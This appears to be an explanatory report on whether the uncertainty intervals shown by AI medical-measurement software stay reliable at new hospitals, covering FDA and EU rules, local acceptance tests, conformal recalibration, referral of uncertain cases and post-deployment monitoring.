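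Wrong measurements sometimes lead to recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) linked 182 recalls to 60 of 950 AI devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures cover AI devices of every kind, and a recall for a wrong measurement doesn't show whether the device understated its uncertainty.

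*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports about machine-learning devices in the FDA's database of adverse events. In 82% of them, the problem involved the device's input data. Only 7% concerned how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. A report of a clinician relying too much on a narrow interval would belong in this smaller group.

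### Why an overconfident interval seldom leads to a report

US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have helped to cause, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they recurred. A single true value outside a 90% interval is not a malfunction, because calibrated 90% intervals exclude the true value for one patient in ten. The error is discovered only if someone measures the true value, which is less likely when the interval is narrow.

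Suppose 50 cardiologists use a program on 10,000 patients, and its 90% intervals have only 60% coverage, as the conformal intervals did on filled hearts in the benchmark. The intervals would miss the true value for about 4,000 patients instead of 1,000. If 3% of the patients later had an MRI scan for some other reason, the scans would reveal about 120 misses among 300 patients. A calibrated program would miss about 30, give or take 10, so the pooled results would clearly show that the program's coverage was too low.

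But each cardiologist sees only about six of the scanned patients, with two or three misses among them. A calibrated program would miss at least two in six about 11% of the time, so two misses are not alarming. Someone has to collect the results from all 50 cardiologists to see the problem.

A large disagreement between the software and a human rater may come from an error in the human rating. Martin and colleagues had experts re-rate 121 X-rays on which BoneXpert and the original human rating differed widely. BoneXpert differed from the experts' average by more than 1.5 years in 6 cases, while the original rating differed by that much in 72. BoneXpert's maker took part in the study, but the result suggests that radiologists who notice such a disagreement will often be right to blame the human reading. If they did so by habit, though, they would miss cases where the program was wrong.

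Harm can also come long after the measurement. Suppose a program reports a true ejection fraction of 33% as 42%, with a narrow uncertainty interval. The patient gets no defibrillator and dies of an abnormal heart rhythm a year later. The medical record shows an ejection fraction well above the threshold for implanting one, so nothing connects the death to the software. A small number of incident reports is thus very weak evidence that a product's intervals are calibrated.

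### The FDA's guidance on image measurements

The FDA's *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022) is the American guidance that deals most directly with image measurements. It covers software that derives quantities such as volumes from medical images. Like all FDA guidance, it is not binding, and manufacturers can meet the legal requirements in another way.

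The FDA recommends that makers include uncertainty in the performance specifications of every imaging function that produces a measurement. The figures should cover the whole operating range, because a program may be less precise for large hearts than for small ones, and should be in the units of the measurement where possible. The FDA also recommends that makers give users this information in the labelling, preferably on screen. If makers can't supply a figure, they should describe the main sources of variability, such as image noise or the patient's anatomy.

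The guidance defines uncertainty as a parameter "characterizing the dispersion of the quantity values" that someone might attribute to the thing measured. A single standard deviation for the whole product would fit this definition, so a manufacturer can follow the guidance without giving each patient an interval. It is also unclear whether the guidance covers bone age, because a quantitative imaging value has to be an objective physical characteristic and bone age rests on experts' ratings.

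The FDA acknowledges that tests under controlled conditions will probably show less uncertainty than clinical use. It lists the manufacturer, model and software version of the imaging machine among the possible sources of error. It expects the most from makers of fully automated software, because no user corrects the output. They should test the software on clinical data that include difficult cases and, depending on the intended use, images from different manufacturers' machines. They should also explain when the output could be wrong without looking wrong.

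That last recommendation nearly addresses overconfidence, but the FDA does not ask makers to count how often true values fall inside the stated range, either at the test sites or at new ones. A maker could provide good evidence of average accuracy, state one uncertainty figure, and never check whether that figure holds at other sites.

Some measures of uncertainty can also miss the most important error. The guidance distinguishes repeatability, which is how closely measurements agree under the same conditions, from reproducibility, which is how closely they agree across different sites, devices or operators. Suppose a program underestimates every volume by 20 mL on a new scanner, but repeated readings of the same patient have a standard deviation of only 3 mL. An interval based on repeatability would extend 5 mL either side of the reading and would almost never contain the true volume. A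 reproducibility study could reveal the problem, but only if it compared that scanner with others.

The FDA therefore lists bias, or systematic error, as a separate quantity to assess. Measuring bias requires true values, which manufacturers can get from phantoms (physical or digital test objects with known properties). But phantoms are simpler than patients, and the FDA warns in its guidance that tests on them may not fully reflect clinical performance.

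For clinical validation, the 2022 guidance refers makers to an older document on evaluating medical software. The FDA withdrew that document in January 2026, according to the Mondaq article *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026).

### The 2025 draft on AI devices

In January 2025 the FDA published a broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It is still a draft, but the agency made finalising it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The FDA had put it on the second-priority list in an earlier year's agenda.

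In the draft, the FDA deals more directly with new hospitals, saying that test data should generally come from sites that did not contribute to the model's development. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate, and it recommends separate results for each site, type of equipment and patient group. It also says that makers should describe the uncertainty in their reference values, including how much clinicians disagree. This information would be especially useful for bone age.

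For continuous outputs, the draft mentions the average error, the root-mean-square error and Bland–Altman analysis, among other methods. In a Bland–Altman analysis, one takes the difference between the device and the reference for each patient, then calculates the mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$ of these differences. The limits of agreement are

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,s_d$$

and contain about 95% of the differences if these follow a normal curve. This is the closest of these methods to a prediction interval, but the limits are usually the same for every patient. If a network gives each image its own standard deviation, Bland–Altman analysis would not show whether those standard deviations are correct.

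The FDA also recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates. A confidence interval shows how precisely a study measured the device's performance, and it can be far narrower than the range of errors for individual patients. In a study of 1,000 patients whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 mL, the 95% confidence interval for the mean error extends about 0.6 mL either side, while the range containing 95% of individual errors extends 19.6 mL. A clinician who mistook the 0.6 mL for the range of individual errors would be very overconfident, even though both figures were correct.

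For software that outputs a patient's risk of disease, the FDA's draft mentions calibration plots, which compare the stated risk with how often the disease occurred. The FDA suggests no equivalent check for the uncertainty interval around a measurement such as a volume. It says makers should explain any calibration of the model's output. It also notes that information about output uncertainty helps reviewers, and suggests repeatability and reproducibility studies to provide it. The FDA therefore asks for evidence that the output is accurate at separate sites, but not that the stated uncertainty is accurate there.

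The draft sets stricter expectations for software that rejects poor images. It compares two hypothetical devices, A and B, that diagnose skin disease from phone photographs. Device A rejects more photographs, including some good images of difficult cases, so it appears more accurate even though both devices use the same model. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating performance as if the model had failed on all of them.

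The same calculation works for coverage. If a program's intervals contain the true value for 90% of the images it accepts, and it rejects 7% of all images, its worst-case coverage over all images is about 84%. This test is harsh because it counts rejected images as failures, even though those patients never receive a wrong interval. But it stops a maker from improving its figures by rejecting more patients, and it shows how many patients would need another measurement.

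According to the draft, telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough on its own to control that risk. If a manufacturer knew that its intervals were too narrow on some scanners, disclosing this in the labelling might not satisfy the agency.

### Planned changes to a model

In August 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on updating AI devices after approval, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, a maker can submit a plan describing the modifications it will make and how it will assess them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each one.

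Such a plan could include recalibrating interval widths with labelled cases from each new hospital. The maker would specify in advance how many cases it needed and what coverage was acceptable. But the maker decides whether to propose this. The plan also covers changes to the software, whereas the intervals can become too narrow when a hospital replaces its scanner and the software stays the same.

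### The EU's rules

The EU regulates medical software mainly through its Medical Device Regulation. The regulation requires makers of devices with a measuring function to state the devices' limits of accuracy, but it does not specify that they must test how often the true value falls within those limits at new sites.

The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including medical AI that needs an independent conformity assessment before sale. This covers most diagnostic imaging software. Article 14, on human oversight, requires makers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and decide not to use it. An interval that is too narrow makes all of this harder, but the article does not mention intervals or set any test for them.

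Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Makers must declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. A system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its environment. One could argue that a heart program whose coverage falls sharply on a new scanner is not robust in this sense. But the article does not name coverage as a metric, so a maker might comply by declaring an average error. How the requirements apply in practice will depend largely on technical standards, which are late.

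Their delay is one reason the EU postponed these duties. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), applies the high-risk requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. The previous date for most such devices was 2 August 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to products already on the market by the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the law's introduction, makers may also keep selling new units of the same type and model. A heart program that went on sale in July 2028 could therefore reach a new hospital in 2029 without having to meet Article 15. However, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. How far this requirement covers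 public hospitals could matter a great deal, since they provide much of Europe's healthcare.

As with the American change plans, a change to the software triggers the new duties, but a change in the patients or scanners does not. If recalibrating the intervals counted as a significant design change, the rule could discourage a maker from correcting them.

The timetable may change again. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 that the device regulations become the main framework for medical AI. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where the device rules already give equivalent protection.

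### The arguments over stricter evidence

The FDA does not set one standard because imaging measurements have so many uses that universal criteria for good performance are difficult to define. The agency's research programme, described in *Evaluation Methods for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, is still studying which measures of performance and uncertainty suit each kind of task.

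There is also political pressure for lighter regulation. In January 2026, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented two updated guidance documents as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation" and promote innovation. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* reports that he also planned a new risk-based framework for AI in a "deregulatory direction" and stressed monitoring products after they go on sale.

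One of those documents covers software that supports clinical decisions. According to Mondaq, the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias from its explanation of which programs are exempt from device regulation. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify for this exemption, so the change does not free heart or bone-age software from review.

European manufacturers object mainly to duplication. Their association, MedTech Europe, had wanted them to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements through the existing device regulations, in a single procedure. It set out its position in *AI Act deal lands* (2026), after negotiators decided that medical devices would stay under those requirements. A single procedure could in principle require just as much evidence about uncertainty as two.

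The difficulty of collecting enough data is a stronger argument against requiring proof of coverage at every hospital. Estimating a coverage of 90% to within about 3.4 percentage points takes 300 patients with known true values. For ejection fraction, that could mean 300 MRI scans, which a small clinic could not easily arrange. In the meantime, its patients would go without software that may well be more accurate than current practice. A manufacturer might also respond by removing the interval from the screen. Clinicians would then get no false reassurance from it, but also no warning about difficult images.

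Critics of the present approach can reply that monitoring devices after sale depends on true values that hospitals rarely collect. Wu and colleagues argue for evaluation at several sites before approval. They trained models to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and found that performance dropped at hospitals other than the one that supplied the training images. Gustafsson and colleagues argue that an overconfident interval can be worse than none, which is a further reason to test the interval as well as the number at its centre.

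The cost argument is also much weaker before approval than at each later hospital. Under the 2025 draft, makers would already collect reference values at several separate sites to calculate the product's average error. If the product displays intervals, the same data would show how many of those values fall inside them. Reporting coverage for each test site would therefore need no additional scans, although the results would be imprecise at sites with few patients. A large drop in coverage at even one site would give buyers a reason to check the intervals on their own patients, but the test results would not establish coverage at the next hospital.

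## Safeguards for deployment and the evidence for each

A hospital cannot tell from a manufacturer's figures whether a program's intervals will be reliable for its own patients. The most direct check is an acceptance test, in which staff run the program on local cases with known true values and count how many of those values fall inside their intervals.

### Testing on local patients before use

The hospital fixes the software version and the pass mark before it looks at any results. It then enrolls consecutive patients from the scanners on which the program will run and gets a true value for each, such as an MRI measurement of ejection fraction. Including only patients who already have an MRI scan would be cheaper, but doctors may order MRI mainly when an ultrasound is hard to read, so the result might not apply to other patients.

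Suppose the 90% intervals contain the true value for 160 of 200 patients. Coverage is 80%, and its 95% range is

$$0.80\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{200}}$$

or about 74% to 86%. The promised 90% lies outside this range. A calibrated program would do this badly less than once in 10,000 tests, so the hospital can rule out bad luck.

Smaller shortfalls take more cases to detect. In the table, a program fails when the whole 95% range lies below 90%. The last three columns give the chance of failing for programs with different true coverage.

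| Local cases | Fails if intervals cover at most | True coverage 90% | True coverage 85% | True coverage 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82 | 1% | 24% | 73% |
| 200 | 170 | 2% | 53% | 97% |
| 600 | 524 | 2% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

With 200 cases, a program whose true coverage is 85% has almost an even chance of passing. Requiring an observed coverage of at least 90% would catch more such programs, but it would also fail a calibrated one about half the time. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, the kidney-disease study, gives a model full marks for coverage on its deployment checklist only if it reaches at least 90% on outside data. The study's outside sample had only 97 patients.

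Staff should also record whether each missed value lies above or below its interval. If 36 of the 40 missed values lie above, the program probably underestimates, and correcting its average error may help more than widening the intervals.

The main burden of such a check is obtaining the true values. For ejection fraction, 200 cases could mean 200 MRI scans. Bone age requires several expert ratings per X-ray, because a good program can fail the check if it is compared with a single rating. Suppose the program's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 years and a single rater's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 years. Intervals that contain 90% of the true bone ages would then contain only about 71% of the single ratings.

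### Groups hidden in the average

A program can pass this test and still fail one group of patients. If the group makes up 5% of the clinic's patients, a test on 200 consecutive patients will include only about ten of its members.

Coverage estimates for small groups are very imprecise. If the intervals contain 16 of 20 true values in one group, coverage is again 80%, but the 95% range runs from about 58% to 92% and now includes the promised coverage. If the group makes up 5% of patients, the hospital would need about 4,000 consecutive patients to get 200 from it. Recruiting extra patients from the small group is quicker, but staff then need to weight the groups by their true shares when they calculate overall coverage.

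Testing many groups also produces false alarms. A calibrated program with a 2% chance of failing the test in each of ten groups has about an 18% chance of failing in at least one. A hospital would do better to choose a few groups in advance, such as those defined by scanner model, age band or body size. Patients with an estimated ejection fraction between 30% and 40% are another useful group, because errors there are most likely to change treatment and the program's own output shows which patients belong to the group.

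Conformal intervals need these checks too, including those that *ConRad* (2026) constructs for numbers calculated from an outlined region of a medical image.

### Recalibrating on local cases

If the program's uncertainty intervals prove unreliable, the hospital or the manufacturer can keep its predictions and reset the interval widths using its errors on local cases. With 200 cases, split conformal prediction uses the 181st smallest error to set the width of a 90% interval.

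A hospital calibrates only once, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that guarantees for a single calibration are informative only when the calibration set is very large. However, under the exact distribution given by Angelopoulos and Bates, 200 cases and a 90% target give a realised coverage with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so it will usually lie between 86% and 94%. The objection is stronger for subgroups, since with 20 cases the standard deviation is about 6 points.

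These figures are numbers of patients, not images. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, the original calibration set had 1,282 images from only about six patients.

The same study recalibrated on half of 2,000 outside images and reached 90.2% coverage on the other half. Coverage on all 2,000 images was already 89.8% with the original threshold, so recalibration had little to correct. The researchers had also made the task easier by removing from the possible answers three cell types that don't occur in the outside collection. The result shows that coverage can hold up on new data, but it gives little evidence of what recalibration does when coverage has fallen.

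Unlike a regression interval, a prediction set can be empty. The sets missed the true cell type for 98 of the 1,000 test images, and 98 sets were empty, so every miss was an empty set. The study treats an empty set as a signal for a pathologist to review the cell, so staff would have looked at all 98 misses. A regression interval that misses the true volume gives no such signal.

Mehrtens and colleagues provide better evidence, because coverage on their tissue images had fallen at the new centres before recalibration restored it. However, their task was also classification. The rank argument behind conformal prediction applies equally to regression, but a test at a hospital where a regression model's coverage had fallen would be more convincing.

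Recalibration restores average coverage by widening the intervals, but it does not improve the predictions. Suppose a program's 90% intervals extend 6 points either side of the estimated ejection fraction, but its errors at a new hospital are twice as large as the developer found. After recalibration, the interval around an estimate of 42% runs from 30% to 54% instead of 36% to 48%. The wider interval includes the 35% threshold for a defibrillator, so the cardiologist now knows that the estimate is inconclusive, but still needs another measurement to determine whether the patient is below the threshold.

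Mehrtens and colleagues warn that collecting a new calibration set for every site could be a very large burden, and they mention a debate over whether the labelled cases would be better used to improve the model. For prostate slides, Gustafsson and Rantalainen found that a small share of local training images improved predictions. Langner and colleagues, who measure body composition from MRI, estimate that adapting their model to different scanners or patients would probably take several hundred new training cases. A hospital with 1,000 labelled cases could give the developer 800 for retraining and keep 200 for calibration, but the two sets must not overlap. Weighted conformal methods need no labels from the new site, but they can't make up for kinds of patient missing from the original calibration set.

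Recalibrated interval widths remain valid only while the patients, scanners and software stay similar to those used for calibration, so a hospital that replaces a scanner has to test them again.

### Checking the image before measuring it

Some unsuitable cases are easy to catch. Before it measures anything, a program can compare the scanner model, the type of view and the patient's age with a list of what the hospital has tested. In the kidney-disease study, seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the second dataset. The study filled in each one with a typical value from the first dataset, so they contained no information about the individual patients. A rule against predicting with missing inputs would have been easy to apply and would have blocked all 97 predictions.

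An image can pass such checks and still look unlike the training images. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction* (Xu, Wang and Fan, 2026) presents a score for detecting such images. Earlier methods train a second network to redraw an image from the main network's internal representation. A poor copy suggests an unfamiliar image, but it may only mean that the main network has discarded details irrelevant to its task, such as blood vessels in an eye photograph. Xu and colleagues therefore redraw the image from two depths of the main network and use the difference between the copies as the score.

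One study trained a network on eye photographs to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, and then mixed in images from elsewhere. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen outside image gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Outside images | Difference between copies | Monte Carlo dropout | Uncertainty in the network's own probabilities |
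|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs (PAPILA) | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Eye photographs (ACRIMA) | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Skin photographs | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Everyday photographs | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

A hospital is unlikely to feed skin photographs into an eye program, so the rows with eye photographs matter most. The 0.38 means the network was generally more certain about the PAPILA photographs than about familiar ones. The new score did much better, at 0.87, but if both sets of scores follow normal curves with equal spread, a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar photographs would still catch only about 48% of those from PAPILA. A single copy scored 0.86 on this collection, so the second copy added little.

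Xu and colleagues tested whether the score detects foreign images, but not whether it detects wrong predictions, and they left regression to future work. In the benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues, a density score accepted most tissue images from a new institution even though the model's prediction intervals had poor coverage on them. An input check can filter out some unsuitable images, but the model can still produce a wrong measurement for an image that passes.

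### Referring uncertain cases

A program can also refer an image to a person when its estimate is too uncertain. Langner and colleagues studied this for six measurements of fat and muscle in UK Biobank, using ensembles of ten networks. Leaving out the measurements with the highest uncertainty steadily reduced the average error. The uncertainty was also high for a person with a wasted leg, for whom several estimates were wrong. When they ran the ensemble on people without reference values, some of the highest uncertainties came from badly positioned patients whom earlier quality checks had missed.

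The intervals were often too narrow, but one scaling factor per measurement largely corrected this. Larger people also got higher uncertainties than their errors justified, which was a harder problem. On normal images, leaving out the people with the largest predicted values worked almost as well as leaving out those with the highest uncertainty. A referral rule based on uncertainty would therefore send many large patients for a second measurement even when the first was accurate, and an obesity clinic might have to refer most of its patients. Some predictions also had large errors but low uncertainty, in cases where the image did not match the reference value.

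Computing time is a minor obstacle. Training all ten networks took about two and a half hours on one consumer graphics card, and the finished ensemble measured about 60 people a second. Handling the referrals is a larger burden for staff, and their workload can grow sharply at a new site.

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, measured that growth. Thyroid nodules are lumps in a gland in the neck, and most are harmless. Five networks estimated the probability that a nodule was cancerous. The program referred an image to a radiologist if the networks disagreed too much or their average probability was in the middle range. Otherwise it recommended a needle biopsy or suggested that none was needed. The researchers then trained five new networks the same way on the original collection, used that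 collection to set the thresholds, and tested the networks and thresholds unchanged on an outside collection.

| Outcome | Original collection (5,000 images) | Outside collection (614 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Biopsy recommended | 60.0% | 36.0% |
| No biopsy suggested | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| Share of biopsy recommendations that were for cancers | 95.1% | 62.4% |

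A stricter version, which the researchers had chosen in advance for the outside test, referred 83.7% of the images.

The program withheld recommendations more often on unfamiliar images, but the ones it made were less reliable. Part of the fall from 95.1% to 62.4% occurred because only 38% of the outside images showed cancers, compared with 71% of the original ones. This difference alone would have lowered the figure to about 83% if the program had handled cancers and harmless nodules exactly as before. The rest of the fall reflects worse performance. None of the outside images for which the program recommended against biopsy showed cancer, but there were only six of these.

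Suppose a clinic scans 200 thyroid nodules a week and allows five minutes for each review. At the original referral rate, 62 reviews would take a radiologist about five hours. At the outside rate, 126 reviews would take more than ten hours. For a heart program, a referral might mean a 45-minute MRI scan, and the same two rates would require about 47 and 95 hours of scanner time. A clinic that planned its staffing from the developer's figures would soon have a backlog and might loosen the threshold to clear it. Even within the original collection, the rate ranged from 23% to 39% across five test groups, so a clinic should measure its own rate during acceptance testing.

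The average network's confidence in its answer ranked errors better than a more complicated uncertainty score, the disagreement between the five networks. With the simpler score, using one network instead of five would have raised the referral rate only from 32.3% to 33.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Hospitals may also want to skip review of predictions with short intervals. Mehrtens and colleagues warn against the equivalent in classification, where some studies trust a prediction only if its conformal set contains a single diagnosis, because the conformal guarantee does not extend to that subset. They recommend methods that choose a confidence threshold to reach a stated accuracy among the accepted cases. On one of their tasks, such a method needed far more than 1,000 calibration images to show any gain once it had rejected about 40% of cases.

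The order of case selection and calibration also matters. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) first selects the cases the model will handle, then calibrates only on the calibration cases that pass the same rule. Similarly, a heart program that refers 29% of 1,000 local cases could use the other 710 to set its interval widths. These widths would suit the patients who actually get an interval, provided the hospital first fixes the referral rule on other data.

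### Tracking coverage during use

After deployment, the hospital can keep testing the program by re-measuring a random sample of patients. Suppose a heart clinic sees 200 patients a week and sends ten of them for MRI. After 20 weeks it has 200 MRI results, enough to detect a fall in coverage from 90% to 80% with near certainty. But by then the program has measured 4,000 patients, and if coverage was 80% throughout, its intervals have missed about 400 more true values than they should have.

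If the clinic re-measured 40 patients a week, it would take five weeks and the same total number of scans to get the same 200 results, with about 100 extra misses. It therefore makes sense to re-measure many patients just after a known change, such as a new scanner or a software update, and fewer once coverage has proved stable.

Scans that doctors order for their own reasons are a poor substitute for a random sample when estimating coverage. Suppose a calibrated program's intervals miss the true value for 10% of patients. Some of these results look odd, so doctors order an MRI for 30% of these patients but only 5% of the others. Misses would then make up 40% of the scanned patients, and the program's coverage would appear to be 60% instead of 90%. Coverage can also appear too high if doctors see short intervals and decide not to order the scans that would reveal the errors.

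A heart can change in the six months between an ultrasound and an MRI scan, so the true value from the MRI may fall outside the interval predicted from the ultrasound even if the program was right. The clinic should therefore count only measurements taken close together. For bone age, where no scan gives a true value, it could ask two or three experts to rate a random sample of X-rays again.

The kidney-disease study shows how useful even a few true values can be. Coverage for its five models fell to between 21% and 25% on the second dataset, so checking a dozen patients would typically reveal about nine misses instead of one. The test was deliberately extreme, because the second dataset had missing inputs and 24% of its patients had kidney disease, compared with 62.5% in the first. The size of the fall therefore doesn't predict what would happen in a heart program, but it shows that excellent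 results on the original data offer little protection.

The study's checklist awards points to models that give a single answer for at least 70% of patients, whether or not the answers are right. Four of the five models scored 4 out of 16 points on the second dataset: two for giving single answers and two that every model received automatically because the code was published. To avoid this flaw, a similar checklist for regression should award points for short intervals only if the intervals achieve their stated coverage.

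### Alarms that need no true values

Between re-measurements, a hospital can monitor figures that the program already produces, such as the average estimate, the average interval length and the share of patients it refers. This doesn't require biopsy results. In the thyroid study, the referral rate doubled on the outside images. In a clinic with 200 patients a week and a usual referral rate of 31%, the rate would vary by chance between about 25% and 37% in most weeks, so a rise to 63% would be obvious within days.

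A hospital can also detect unfamiliar images more reliably by averaging their scores over many patients. By the same rough calculation as before, the PAPILA photographs score about 1.6 standard deviations higher than familiar ones. That difference is too small to identify each photograph reliably, but the average score of 50 such photographs would be more than 11 standard errors above the average for familiar ones.

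A drawback of this sensitivity is that, with 200 images, even a shift of 0.3 standard deviations stands out clearly, although it may do no harm, as in one of Lee's supply-chain tasks.

An alarm can also fail to go off when coverage drops sharply. In the kidney-disease study, one model returned no answer for 53% of patients in the second dataset, up from 3% in the first, and counting these cases would have revealed the problem. Another model gave a single answer for every patient in the second dataset, up from 93% in the first. It would have seemed to improve, even though its coverage was 24%.

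An alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to collect true values. After an alarm, the clinic could re-measure the next 50 patients and count the program as failing if its intervals contain the true value for 39 or fewer. A calibrated program would fail this test about 1% of the time, and one whose coverage had dropped to 60% would fail it more than 99% of the time. The test would catch a drop to 80% only about 40% of the time, so the clinic would still need the larger regular sample.

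### When to repeat, withhold or switch off

These checks protect patients only if staff know what to do with the results. When a measurement decides a treatment, the simplest rule is to repeat it whenever the interval contains the threshold. An interval that lies entirely on one side of the threshold needs no second scan even if it is long, while a fairly short one that contains the threshold of 35% does.

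The workload depends on the patients and the interval length. The table shows the share of patients whose interval would contain an ejection fraction of 35% in two hypothetical clinics where the estimates are normally distributed.

| Clinic | Intervals of ±10 points | Intervals of ±15 points |
|---|---|---|
| General heart clinic (average estimate 58%, standard deviation 10) | 10% | 21% |
| Heart-failure clinic (average estimate 45%, standard deviation 12) | 45% | 64% |

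If local recalibration widens the intervals from ±10 to ±15 points, the general clinic has to repeat twice as many measurements. A heart-failure clinic would have to repeat nearly two thirds of its measurements and might decide that the program isn't worth using for this purpose. This rule cannot help patients whose interval is narrow and wrong but does not include the threshold. A cardiologist whose own reading falls outside the interval has good reason to repeat the measurement, and the random sample catches some of the remaining errors.

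The program should give no measurement, and say plainly that it has made none, when a required input is missing, when the scanner or type of patient was not part of the acceptance test, or when the image fails the input check. Showing an estimate with a very wide interval instead would be riskier, because the trial by He and colleagues suggests that cardiologists stay close to the first number they see.

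If a program's intervals fail but its average error is still acceptable, the hospital could hide the intervals and keep showing the estimates until it has recalibrated. If the average error has also grown, the hospital should hide the estimates too.

None of these studies tested who should be able to switch a program off. One workable arrangement lets any clinician disregard the output for a single patient and gives a named person, such as the head of the ultrasound department, the power to suspend the program for everyone. That person should not need the manufacturer's agreement. The hospital should set the trigger for suspension in advance, for example 39 or fewer of 50 reference measurements falling inside the program's intervals, because staff who have come to rely on the program may otherwise dismiss each bad result as a fluke.

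The same person could restart the program only after it passed another acceptance test on new patients. In the meantime, sonographers would measure by hand. In the trial by He and colleagues, the AI saved them about two minutes per examination, so suspending a similar program at a clinic with 200 patients a week would add roughly seven hours of work each week.
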